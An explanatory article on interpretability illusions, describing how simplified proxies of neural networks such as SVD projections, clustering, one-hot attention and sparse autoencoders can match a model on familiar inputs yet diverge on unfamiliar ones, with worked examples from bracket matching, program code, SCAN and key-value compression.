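# When simplified models of neural networks mislead about unfamiliar inputs

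## How do researchers explain a network by simplifying it?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, so no programmer ever wrote down what the steps in between mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work those steps out. Inside a language model, every word or piece of a word is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are hard to study because people cannot visualize points in a thousand dimensions.

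Researchers usually explain a network by simplifying part of it. They reduce its internal vectors to two or three dimensions and plot them, sort the vectors into a few groups, or replace a complicated component with one they can read. Each method in effect builds a copy of the network in which a simpler version replaces some internal part. The copy is a simplified proxy, and the trained network it is meant to explain is the original model. Researchers study the proxy and then draw conclusions about the original. This works only if the proxy is faithful, meaning that it matches what the original model does, and faithfulness is always relative to a particular set of inputs. Inputs that resemble the training data (in distribution) are the easiest to check, but researchers are often interested in inputs that differ from it systematically (out of distribution).

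In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman, Andrew Lampinen, Lucas Dixon, Danqi Chen and Asma Ghandeharioun showed that a proxy can approximate the original model well on its training data and still fail to capture its behavior out of distribution. The title comes from their warning that the understanding people gain from a simplified representation "may be an illusion". They first posted the paper in December 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024.

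### Keys, queries and three ways to simplify them

The paper's main simplifications all act on the attention head, a component of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. An attention head lets each position in a sequence take in information from earlier positions. For every position it computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may read, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights:

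weight on position j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The full set of weights is called the attention pattern, and a position "attends to" another when the weight there is large. Because of the exponential, a key that scores 5 points higher than another gets about 148 times as much weight.

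Singular value decomposition (SVD) reduces the number of dimensions that the keys and queries span. Friedman and colleagues ran the original model on 1,000 training sequences and collected the keys and queries. SVD finds the direction along which these vectors are largest overall, then the largest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The proxy keeps only the top k directions. It replaces each query q with VVᵀq, where the columns of the matrix V are those directions, and does the same to each key. The rest of the network runs as before. Keeping every direction reproduces the original model, while keeping only two or three lets a person plot everything the head uses to choose where to attend.

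Clustering is a cruder method. The k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centers among the sampled vectors so that the total squared distance from the vectors to their nearest centers is small. The proxy then replaces each key and query with its nearest center, which turns the scoring into a lookup table. With 16 centers for queries and 16 for keys, for example, the head can produce at most 256 different scores, few enough for a person to check one by one.

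One-hot attention changes the softmax rather than the keys and queries, giving all the weight to the highest-scoring position. It needs no sample of data, whereas the directions in SVD and the centers in k-means depend on which sequences the researcher used.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had already used SVD in this way on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied the attention heads that, in a multiple-choice question, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer. From 1,024 prompts they took the keys at the answer letters and the queries at the final position, subtracted the averages, and found that three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 percent of the variance. Reducing the keys and queries to those three directions did not reduce performance on ordinary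 questions. In the reduced space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query points toward the corner of the right answer.

These three dimensions appear to encode "Nth item in the list", which Lieberum and colleagues tested by relabeling the answers. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the standard measure of prediction error). So part of what the picture showed was general and part was specific to the letters ABCD, but a reader can't tell the two apart from the picture alone.

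Researchers still simplify networks this way. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues for applying SVD to a head's weights, citing evidence that the features a head uses tend to line up with the resulting directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a different method to look for low-dimensional features in the keys and queries of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

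Other researchers replace much more than a head. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the components that process each position separately, and studied the resulting "replacement model" as a proxy for the original. The substitute, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the MLPs' outputs as sums of a few learned features. In an 18-layer model, the largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, after prompts that were easy for the original had been excluded. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. They acknowledge that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they test the mechanisms separately by perturbing features and observing what changes downstream.

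### Measuring whether the proxy matches

Friedman and colleagues compared proxy and original in two places. Inside the head, they compared attention patterns by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a is the original pattern, b the proxy's, and m the average of the two, then

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m), where KL(a‖m) = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/mⱼ)

The result is zero for identical patterns and reaches its maximum, log 2, when the two patterns share no position at all. At the output end the measure is simpler: do the two models make the same prediction? For a set of inputs P, write

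F(P) = probability that proxy and original give the same output on an input from P

faithfulness drop = F(in) − F(out)

where "in" and "out" stand for inputs in and out of distribution. (The paper's own term for the drop is a generalization gap.) A proxy that agreed with the original on 99 percent of familiar inputs and 90 percent of unfamiliar ones would have a drop of 9 percentage points.

F measures agreement between the proxy and the original model, not correctness. A proxy that gets the right answer where the original model errs counts as unfaithful, as it should, because anyone relying on the proxy would have failed to foresee the error. A proxy can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Its attention may move from one position to another that carries the same information, which raises the divergence without changing the output. Even a small shift in attention can change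 the output when the decision is close.

### What an explanation looks like: the bracket model

Nobody knows the correct algorithm for most of what language models do, so it is hard to judge whether a simplified description of their internals is accurate. Bracket matching is an exception because its correct algorithm is known. A Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced bracket sequences with a given number of bracket types. With round and square brackets, it includes ([]) but not ([)]. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. In ([]), the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 0.

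A network trained on such sequences has to predict what may come next. Opening brackets are easy, since any type is allowed until the depth limit, if there is one. A closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back. An ordinary program would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives, but a Transformer has no stack.

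Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that a self-attention network needs only two layers to process nested sequences whose depth never exceeds some limit D. They proved this by designing such a network by hand.

The first layer computes depth. Each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, so the average at position i is the depth divided by i. A further step removes the division and turns the depth d into a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan(d/(D + 2 − d)). Plain numbers would not work because attention gives more weight to larger dot products, so a query of 2 would score higher against a key of 5 than against a key of 2. On the circle, the dot product is exactly 1 when two depths are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

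The second layer finds the bracket to be closed. Write **d** for the point on the circle, n for the length of the sequence, and o for a marker that is 1 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones. The score that position i gives to position j is

20D²(**d**ᵢ·**d**ⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The first term is big enough to rule out every position at the wrong depth. Among those that remain, the last term favors opening brackets, and j/n, which never exceeds 1, breaks ties toward the most recent. After the third symbol of ([]), the depth is 1 and the only opening bracket at that depth is the round one at the start, so the next closing bracket has to be round. In ([]{, the square and curly brackets both opened at depth 2, and the tie-break selects the curly one because it came later. A start symbol, treated as an opening bracket at depth 0, covers the case where nothing is left open.

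Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had already found signs of something similar in two-layer networks trained on bracket sequences. Attention in the second layer was "virtually hard", with each symbol attending to a single position, either the last unmatched opening bracket or the start symbol. Replacing such a head's attention with one-hot attention hardly seems to simplify it.

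Friedman and colleagues used simplified proxies to study their own bracket model. SVD plots of the second layer's keys and queries suggest that these vectors are arranged by nesting depth, as a depth-matching step requires, and the k-means clusters suggest the same arrangement. Someone who knew the hand-designed algorithm might conclude from these patterns alone that the trained network had rediscovered it.

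Other results fit the stack-like picture less well. Yao and colleagues note that the stack-like attention pattern becomes less systematic as sequences get deeper, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning the depth encoding. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a version without a start symbol. It was close to perfect on sequences with two bracket types and lengths seen in training, but its attention almost never matched what a stack would do. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that many attention patterns, stack-like or not, can solve the task, so a model that solves it need not have stack-like attention. It also reports that typical second-layer patterns in trained two-layer models do not exactly match a stack.

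These discrepancies matter because an algorithm is used to predict how the network will behave on new inputs. If the network really runs the algorithm above, it should handle any new arrangement of brackets up to depth D, since no step refers to a particular arrangement. Beyond that depth, there is no guarantee. The effect of length is harder to predict. Yao and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 700 symbols and tested them on sequences up to twice as long. Networks that represented position as a single steadily growing number stayed near-perfect, while those with the two standard position encodings failed. "It matches depths" would have fairly summarized the intended solution in every case, but no one could have used that summary to predict which networks would fail.

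### Other "interpretability illusions"

The phrase "interpretability illusion" has two other uses, neither of which involves a simplified proxy. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used it for single neurons that seem to have a clear meaning until the dataset changes. For neuron 221 in the language model BERT, the most strongly activating sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates. The neurons examined in the paper showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

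*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how subspace patching can mislead. In this method, a researcher copies one direction of a network's internal vector from one input to another and checks whether the output changes. The chosen direction can be a blend of one that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching the blend changes the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses that direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion", though they call the work extremely valuable. They calculate that, under the same definition, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as plainly genuine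 in their toy example would count as an illusion.

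## Do the simplified versions predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs?

Friedman and colleagues compared simplified models with the originals on balanced brackets, program code, and a small artificial language of commands. In many of the comparisons, though not all, the simplified model matched the original less closely on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. On those unfamiliar inputs, the simplified models sometimes did worse at the task than the originals and sometimes better.

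### Brackets in new arrangements

The bracket task comes from *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether Transformers learn nesting or only a shortcut that fits the training data. The sentences are built from 20 types of bracket and nest at most 10 deep. The paper defines a sentence's structure as its pattern of openings and closings, ignoring the types, so ([]) and {()} have the same structure, while [] has a different one. A network that has memorized particular arrangements should fail on structures that never occurred in training.

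The scoring counts only closing brackets whose opening bracket is at least 10 tokens back. A prediction is correct if the network ranks the right closing type highest out of 20, so random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Murty and colleagues found that accuracy on new structures keeps rising long after accuracy on familiar data has leveled off.

Friedman and colleagues trained a much smaller network, a two-layer Transformer with 32 dimensions, on this task. They used 200,000 training sentences and repeated the training with three random seeds. There were four test sets. The first contained structures that also occur in the training data. The second and third contained unseen structures, one in short sentences and the other in long ones. The fourth contained sentences nested more than 10 levels deep, deeper than any training sentence.

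The original model generalizes well, with near-perfect accuracy on unseen structures and about 75 percent accuracy on deeper inputs. A faithful proxy would have to reproduce both the correct answers and the errors.

The SVD proxies do not reliably predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. When only four dimensions are kept for the keys and queries, the proxy and the original give the same prediction almost 100 percent of the time on seen structures, but agreement is clearly lower on each of the other three test sets. A researcher who tested only on seen structures could therefore put too much trust in a four-dimensional account of the network.

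Keeping more dimensions does not remove the problem. At nesting depths 11 and 12, just past the training limit, the original model still succeeds but a proxy with eight dimensions fails. Someone who had studied only the proxy would wrongly expect the network to fail as soon as the nesting went deeper than in training.

The way the proxies fail is informative too. When a proxy attends to the wrong position, that position tends to be an even number of steps away from the right one. Each bracket changes the depth by exactly one, up or down, so two positions an even number of steps apart have depths that are both odd or both even. A proxy that should pick a bracket at depth 12 might therefore pick one at depth 10, but would seldom pick one at depth 11. The proxies have kept the difference between odd and even depths and blurred the exact depth. (Strictly, the errors can't tell us whether the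 surviving information is about depth or about position in the sentence, because the two are odd and even together.)

This bears on whether the network matches bracket depths exactly. In many easy sentences, a rough estimate of the depth, plus whether it is odd or even, is enough to find the right bracket. This procedure is weaker than exact matching, but the two give different results only when there are several open brackets at similar depths.

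### When the proxy does better than the network

One-hot attention, a proxy that puts all of a head's attention on the highest-scoring position, gives the opposite result. It is faithful to the original model on seen structures and on both sets of unseen structures. It diverges only on inputs with greater depth, where it is more accurate than the original.

The proxy is still unfaithful there. This kind of mismatch may be harder to notice than an outright failure, because the one-hot version looks more like the textbook stack algorithm than the real network does, and it gives the same answers as that algorithm.

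Why should forcing the attention onto one position help? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved something that bears on this. Suppose the highest and lowest scores in a head never differ by more than δ. Then, with n positions to choose from, and at the usual softmax setting,

weight on any one position ≤ exp(δ)/n

If δ stays fixed while n grows, the head has to spread its attention out, however sharp it was on short inputs. The paper shows that δ stays bounded as n grows in Transformers with a finite vocabulary. When the language model Gemma 2B processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the average δ across heads was 5.69. By the formula above, a head with that δ can put at most about 7 percent of its attention on any one of 4,000 positions.

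The theorem covers longer inputs, not deeper ones, so it doesn't settle the bracket case. But deeper sentences also have more brackets open at once, and each can take some attention away from the right one. If the right bracket has lost weight to the others but still has the highest score, one-hot attention restores the right answer. The proxy's better accuracy suggests that this happens often in the bracket network, and that past depth 10 the ranking of positions holds up better than the margin between them.

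This may not hold elsewhere. Veličković and colleagues warn that applying hard attention to a trained Transformer can lower its accuracy. A head becomes sharp by growing large weights, which encourage overfitting. An overfitted head is more likely to give the wrong item the highest score, and hard attention then attends only to that item.

### Do simpler models generalize better?

The two results support opposite answers to the old question of whether to prefer simpler explanations. Scientists have long preferred them when building theories and models, though *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, discusses reasons to reconsider that preference. Applied to neural networks, the preference would suggest that a trained network is a clean algorithm plus some clutter, and that simplifying it removes the clutter, so the proxy should generalize at least as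 well as the original.

One-hot attention behaves as this idea predicts, but SVD does not. The network reduced by SVD still handles familiar structures but can no longer go beyond them, so some of what looked like clutter was useful, though familiar inputs seldom needed it. Simplicity alone doesn't tell you whether a simplified network will handle new inputs. That depends on whether the simplification removes something those inputs need.

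The principle that simpler models generalize better may not apply to proxies. Arguments for simplicity are usually about choosing between models fitted to the data, but with a proxy, nobody has retrained the rest of the network to work with the simplified piece. Even where a simpler version does generalize better, that justifies using it for the task but gives no reason to believe the original model works the same way.

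### How unfamiliar are the unseen structures?

The paper's appendix reveals a weak point in the bracket comparison. Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the same distribution as the training data. Almost all of them had unseen structures, and the proxies did about as well on them as on the long sentences with unseen structures. The test set of seen structures contains only sentences of at most 30 tokens.

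Simple counting shows why. Ignoring the depth limit, which hardly matters at these lengths, a balanced sentence of 2n brackets can have

(2n)! / (n! (n+1)!)

different structures. That is 42 for 10 brackets, about 208,000 for 24 brackets, and about 9.7 million for 30. Even if every one of the 200,000 training sentences had 30 brackets, they would cover only about 2 percent of the structures of that length. For longer sentences, practically every structure is new, including those in any ordinary held-out test set.

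"Unseen structure" does not mean "out of distribution" in the usual sense. If F(in) is agreement on fresh samples from the training distribution, the faithfulness drop on long unseen structures is close to zero. The experiment largely measured the difference between short sentences and typical ones. Some of the apparent drop may come from length or difficulty, since a longer sentence has more brackets to confuse. This is an inference from the appendix that the paper itself does not draw.

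A researcher would not have needed an unusual test set to discover that the four-dimensional proxy was a poor guide to the network. Testing it on an ordinary fresh sample would have revealed the lower agreement.

In the bracket results, agreement is also lower on short sentences with unseen structures, where the objection about length mostly doesn't apply. It still applies in part because the training data almost certainly contain all 42 structures with 10 brackets, so even the "short" unseen structures must come from the longer and more complicated end of the range.

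Deeper nesting is a real departure from the training data, because no amount of fresh sampling would produce it. The fair baseline for the SVD proxies is their agreement with the network on fresh samples, not on the easy structures seen in training. Against that baseline, the drop is smaller than it first appears. The one-hot result needs no such correction, because that proxy was already faithful on long sentences with unseen structures. Neither length nor a new arrangement therefore explains why it diverges from the network when the nesting gets deeper. This is probably the clearest drop in faithfulness in the bracket experiments, and the proxy outperforms the network in this case.

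### Program code

In a less artificial test, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code nested at most three levels deep. They then tested the models on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged, so each comparison shows how much the model depends on what that simplification removed.

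The proxies were significantly less faithful on the new languages than on Java (p ≤ 0.005). The main text reports no drop on deeper Java, although one appendix figure's caption seems to contradict this.

Length can't explain the drop in agreement this time. Agreement falls on the Go samples, which are shorter on average than the Java ones, but not on the deeper Java samples, which are longer. Difficulty is harder to rule out. A model trained on Java is likely to make less confident predictions in PHP, so a small disturbance could change more of them. Agreement could then fall even if the proxy approximated the head as well as before. Whatever the cause, lower agreement makes the proxy less reliable for predicting what the model will do.

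Depth mattered a lot for brackets and apparently little for Java, probably because the two tests score different characters. The bracket test scores only distant closing brackets, all of which depend on nesting. Most characters in a Java function belong to names, keywords and spaces, which a model can predict without tracking nesting depth. A failure that affected only the closing brackets would barely change an average over all characters.

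Averages can hide other failures in the same way. Friedman and colleagues simplified a head that resembles an induction head. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and attending to what came next. If a function has already used the name totalCount and the programmer types "tot" again, such a head can attend to the "a" that followed "tot" the first time. When the head was simplified, agreement on the characters of repeated words fell to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages.

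Copying a name works much the same way in any programming language, so a person who understood this head's job would reasonably expect the explanation to carry over from Java to Go. The verbal explanation may well carry over, since the head probably still looks for earlier occurrences, but the simplified version of the head loses the ability to find them reliably. However, 75 percent is already poor on familiar code, so a researcher who had looked at repeated words separately should have been worried about the simplified version before testing it on a new language.

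### A language of commands

In the third task, SCAN, a model translates short commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. Researchers use it to test whether a network can recombine what it has learned. In the "add jump" test, the model must handle "jump" in combinations where it saw only other verbs in training. The length test requires longer sequences of actions than those in training.

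Friedman and colleagues found no drop in faithfulness on the "add jump" test set and a small drop on the length test set. "Add jump" is a systematic change of the kind that might expose a bad proxy, yet the simplified model matched the original as well as it did on familiar inputs. Together with the result on deeper Java, this shows that a change that looks large to a person may not affect how well a simplification matches the original, so nobody could have told from the descriptions which test sets were safe.

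### Small models, and what larger ones suggest

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small models, a limited range of tasks and only some of the possible ways to simplify a network. They leave it to further work to determine whether large language models behave the same way.

Some evidence on larger models comes from engineering work that wasn't meant to explain them. As a language model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. This store takes up a lot of memory, and one way to shrink it is to project the vectors onto fewer dimensions, much as an SVD proxy does. Engineers who do this need to know whether directions chosen on one kind of text will work on another.

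The simplified versions often work poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose directions using Wikipedia text and measured how much of the vectors was lost when projected onto them. The error was 0.035 on the Wikipedia text and 0.255, about seven times as high, on news articles that the model had to summarize. Updating the directions on a short stretch of the news text reduced the error to 0.097, so most of the increase came from a poor fit between the directions and the new text rather than from news being inherently hard to compress.

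The shift can also happen within a single conversation. Li, Shao and Chen (2026), in *TraceKV*, compressed the keys and values of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, to half their dimensions. They chose which directions to keep using the inputs from one set of questions, then tested them on another set. The average error was 8.02 on the new inputs and 10.27 on the reasoning the model then wrote. The compressed model's predictions also drifted further from the original's as the reasoning grew longer.

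When Li and colleagues included the model's own reasoning in the data used to choose the directions, the two errors became 7.96 and 8.88, and the gap between them shrank from 2.25 to 0.92. Some of the original gap was therefore due to a mismatch between the fitting data and the testing data, and some may be because reasoning text is harder to compress. The bracket experiments have the same ambiguity, but they lack a measurement like this one that helps to separate the two explanations.

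More reassuringly, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Loki* that, in 11 language models, the number of dimensions needed to capture 90 percent of the variance in a layer's keys was consistent across three datasets. However, two datasets can need the same number of dimensions without needing the same ones, and all three consisted of ordinary English text. The keys are also hard to visualize, since models with 128-dimensional keys needed around 80 dimensions on average, far more than a person can plot.

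## Why do the simplified versions fail, and can they be repaired?

Friedman and colleagues offer two possible reasons why proxies built with SVD or clustering stop matching the original model. The researcher may have fitted the simplification on too narrow a sample of inputs, or the simplification may have kept the largest parts of the network's vectors and dropped a smaller part that new inputs depend on. A broader sample would fix the first problem but not the second.

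### Too narrow a sample

Suppose an attention head's keys and queries have only three directions, and activations along them are uncorrelated. The average squared activation along the three is (4, 1, 0) on familiar inputs and (4, 1, 9) on new inputs. A researcher who fits SVD on familiar inputs and keeps two directions will keep the first two and lose nothing. On new inputs, keeping those two loses 9 of the total 14, while keeping the first and third would lose only 1. The researcher could not have learned this from the familiar inputs, because activation along the third direction was always zero there.

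Deeply nested brackets may be a real case of this. Friedman and colleagues took keys and queries from sentences nested deeper than any in training and plotted them along the directions they had fitted on training data. The deeper levels fall roughly where expected but are less clearly separated. The network may tell them apart using other directions that the fit dropped because shallow sentences don't need them. Friedman and colleagues expect clustering to become more faithful if the sample includes deeper sentences, though they discuss this only as a possibility. Zhu and colleagues' work on compressing keys and values gives some direct support, since updating the directions on the new text removed most of the extra error.

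But a narrow sample is a poor explanation for the failures on unseen bracket structures. The sample used for SVD came from the training data, and the proxies do about as badly on new sentences from the same distribution, so they fail even on inputs that resemble the sample.

### Features that matter but are weak

For the second explanation, imagine a bracket network in which the key and the query for nesting depth d are both

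(10·(−1)^d, 3 cos 30d°, 3 sin 30d°)

The first number in each vector is 10 at even depths and −10 at odd ones. The other two place the depth on a circle of radius 3, like the hours on a clock face. Every vector has a squared length of 100 + 9 = 109, so the odd-even direction holds 100/109, or 92 percent, of the total, even if the researcher fits SVD on all depths from 1 to 12 equally. Keeping only this direction could therefore sound like an excellent approximation.

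At depth 2, with brackets open at depths 1 and 2, the one-direction proxy scores them −100 and 100 and picks the right one. At depth 4, with four brackets open, the scores are:

| Depth of open bracket | Full head | Odd-even direction only | Two weak directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 104.5 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −92.2 | −100 | 7.8 |
| 4 (correct) | 109 | 100 | 9 |

In the full head, the correct bracket leads by 4.5 points, so softmax gives it about 90 times as much weight. In the proxy, depths 2 and 4 tie. More data would not break the tie, because the fit already included every depth. The last column shows that a proxy that dropped the strongest direction and kept the two weak ones would pick the right bracket at every depth, though by a smaller margin, so a direction's size has little to do with its importance here.

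This invented network is an exaggeration, since odd and even depths in the real one separate along the third-strongest direction, not the first. But the real proxies made the same kind of mistake, attending an even number of steps away from the right bracket. The fitting sample wasn't narrow in the relevant way, so weak features look like the better explanation for the failures on unseen structures. At greater depths, weak features and a narrow sample may both contribute.

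To explain why a network might represent an important feature only weakly, Friedman and colleagues cite Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. It found that a feature's strength can depend on extraneous factors, such as how common the feature is in the training data and how difficult it is to compute. If so, SVD will systematically tend to discard rare and complicated features, and the inputs that need those features are often unfamiliar ones.

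Neither explanation covers one-hot attention, the proxy that outperformed the network on deep nesting. This proxy isn't fitted to data, so a broader sample wouldn't change it, and it already uses the full keys and queries. To match the network on deep nesting, it would have to reproduce the network's tendency to spread its attention too widely.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

SVD describes every input with the same few directions. The more recent approach is to learn a very large set of directions, called a dictionary, and to use only a few of them for any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two stages. Its encoder turns an internal vector h into a long list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

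ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a constant. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it substitutes for the MLP's computation. In either case, replacing the real vector with ĥ and running the rest of the network gives a simplified proxy.

The dictionaries are large. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, whose internal vectors have 768 numbers. Both explanations above still apply, because researchers train the dictionary on a particular body of text, and the training rewards a small reconstruction error. Leaving out a weak feature adds little to that error.

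Some evidence suggests that SAEs lose information needed to handle new inputs. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, SAE features did worse on out-of-distribution tasks than baselines that used the model's full, dense activations. We can't tell from this result alone whether the cause was narrow training text or weak features.

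### Measuring the misalignment

Lim and colleagues concentrate on the narrow-sample problem. For a given set of inputs, they take the r directions with the largest average squared activation and call the space these span the active subspace. They also take the r strongest directions of the dictionary. Their "faithfulness gap" is the distance between the dictionary's subspace and the one that is active on new inputs:

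Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

Here Π is the matrix that projects a vector onto a subspace, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Δ's name makes it easy to confuse with the faithfulness drop, but Δ compares two subspaces and doesn't involve predictions.

Their Proposition 2 connects Δ to how much of the new activations the dictionary's subspace misses. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the average squared activations on new inputs along the d principal directions, and let the excess loss be the amount the dictionary's subspace loses beyond what the best r directions would lose. Then

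½(λ_r − λ_{r+1})Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ½(λ₁ − λ_d)Δ²

In the first example above, the values on new inputs are 9, 4 and 1, in order, and r is 2. The dictionary covers the directions with values 4 and 1, while the best choice covers those with 9 and 4. The two projection matrices differ by 1 in each of two diagonal entries, so Δ² = 2. The excess loss is 9 − 1 = 8. The lower bound is ½ · 3 · 2 = 3 and the upper bound is ½ · 8 · 2 = 8. The excess loss equals the upper bound because the dictionary omits the strongest direction and includes the weakest.

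The second example shows a failure that the proposition doesn't account for. With r = 1, the proxy covers exactly the strongest direction, which is the odd-even one. The faithfulness gap and the excess loss are both zero, but the proxy still can't find the right bracket at depth 4.

### A two-step repair

To adapt a dictionary to new inputs, Lim and colleagues change only the directions in W. They keep the encoder fixed, so the same features activate with the same strengths as before. They first estimate the active subspace from a sample of the new inputs and rotate the dictionary into it, choosing the rotation that keeps the dictionary closest to the original. Then they refit the directions by regression to reconstruct the new activations, penalizing directions that leave the new subspace or move far from the rotated dictionary. Once the settings are chosen, the procedure takes half a second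 for GPT-2 Small.

They tested the repair on web text from after each model's training cutoff, on financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to make language models state falsehoods. Their main measure, comprehensiveness, asks how much the 32 most important features matter:

comprehensiveness = (s_all − s_without) / |s_all − s_none|

The three quantities are the model's scores for the target word with all features in place, with the top 32 removed, and with every feature removed. For GPT-2's transcoder on HaluEval, the repair raised comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.963, while the best method that involves further training reached 0.921. On the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, with a publicly available SAE, the same repair raised comprehensiveness only from 0.7892 to 0.7936.

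All three scores come from runs in which the reconstruction has already replaced the real vector. Comprehensiveness therefore describes the proxy's internal workings, and a proxy could score well while disagreeing with the original model. The change in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real vector is a closer measure of faithfulness. On HaluEval, the repair cut that change from 0.0473 to 0.0014 for GPT-2's transcoder and from 0.0652 to 0.0602 for Llama's.

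Lim and colleagues' most informative test applied only the first step, rotating GPT-2's transcoder into the active subspace. This reduced the faithfulness gap on HaluEval from 7.63 to exactly 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The refit alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised comprehensiveness to 0.85. Both steps together left a gap of 1.59 and gave the best comprehensiveness. A perfect geometric fit made the explanation worse by comprehensiveness, the paper's own causal measure. One likely reason is that the rotation squeezes all 24,576 features into 32 dimensions and alters what each one contributes, with no check against actual activations.

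Rotation isn't always harmful. When Lim and colleagues used the rotation alone for GPT-2's SAE, comprehensiveness on HaluEval rose from 1.134 to 1.303. (Scores can exceed 1 because removing some features can lower the target word's score more than removing all of them.) They kept 512 of the 768 dimensions, which discards far less.

Results for the unrepaired dictionaries also cast doubt on whether the gap predicts failure. With r set to 64, GPT-2's transcoder had nearly the same gap on the financial filings (9.79) as on HaluEval (9.97), out of a possible 11.31. But its comprehensiveness was 0.737 on HaluEval and 1.025 on the filings, slightly above the 1.011 it scored on held-out text like the training data. Pythia-1.4B's transcoder scored lower on familiar text, at 0.746, than on any of the three unfamiliar sets. Scores on different texts may not be strictly comparable, but these show little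 sign of a general decline on unfamiliar text for the repair to reverse.

Some of the improvement is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs. When Lim and colleagues adapted GPT-2's transcoder to familiar held-out text, comprehensiveness rose from 1.011 to 1.109. They attribute this to small differences between any sample and the full training data, but the refit could equally be improving a dictionary that was never optimal.

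Changing a feature's direction might also change its meaning, which would make any label a researcher had given it out of date. For one prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American", three features went from favoring unrelated words over nationalities before the repair (−0.55) to favoring nationalities after it (+1.39). However, Lim and colleagues had picked those three for their effect after the repair. When they picked nationality features using the unrepaired dictionary, the average moved only from 1.31 to 1.39. Across three groups of features chosen this way, 93 to 96 percent of the contributions kept their sign, which suggests that most labels would still be accurate.

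The larger limitation is that the repair needs the new inputs. Lim and colleagues used about 2,000 prompts from each new source to estimate the subspace, and they chose the method's settings, including r, by how well it performed on samples from that source. The repair is useful to someone who already has financial filings and wants to study how a model processes them, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with a kind of input that nobody has collected yet.

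### Without a sample of the new inputs

One way around this is to choose better training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model itself had written, given only the marker that opens a document. They argue that outside datasets contain material the model never learned to handle, and that an SAE trained on them picks up features of the dataset rather than of the model.

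Training SAEs on the model's own text has had mixed results. Cho and colleagues trained each SAE twice from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared both times. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 percent matched when the SAE was trained on the model's own text, against 13 to 22 percent for three instruction datasets, but ordinary web text mostly did better than the model's own. The SAEs trained on the model's own text did better in 12 of 18 comparisons that tested a simple classifier on what the SAE preserved.

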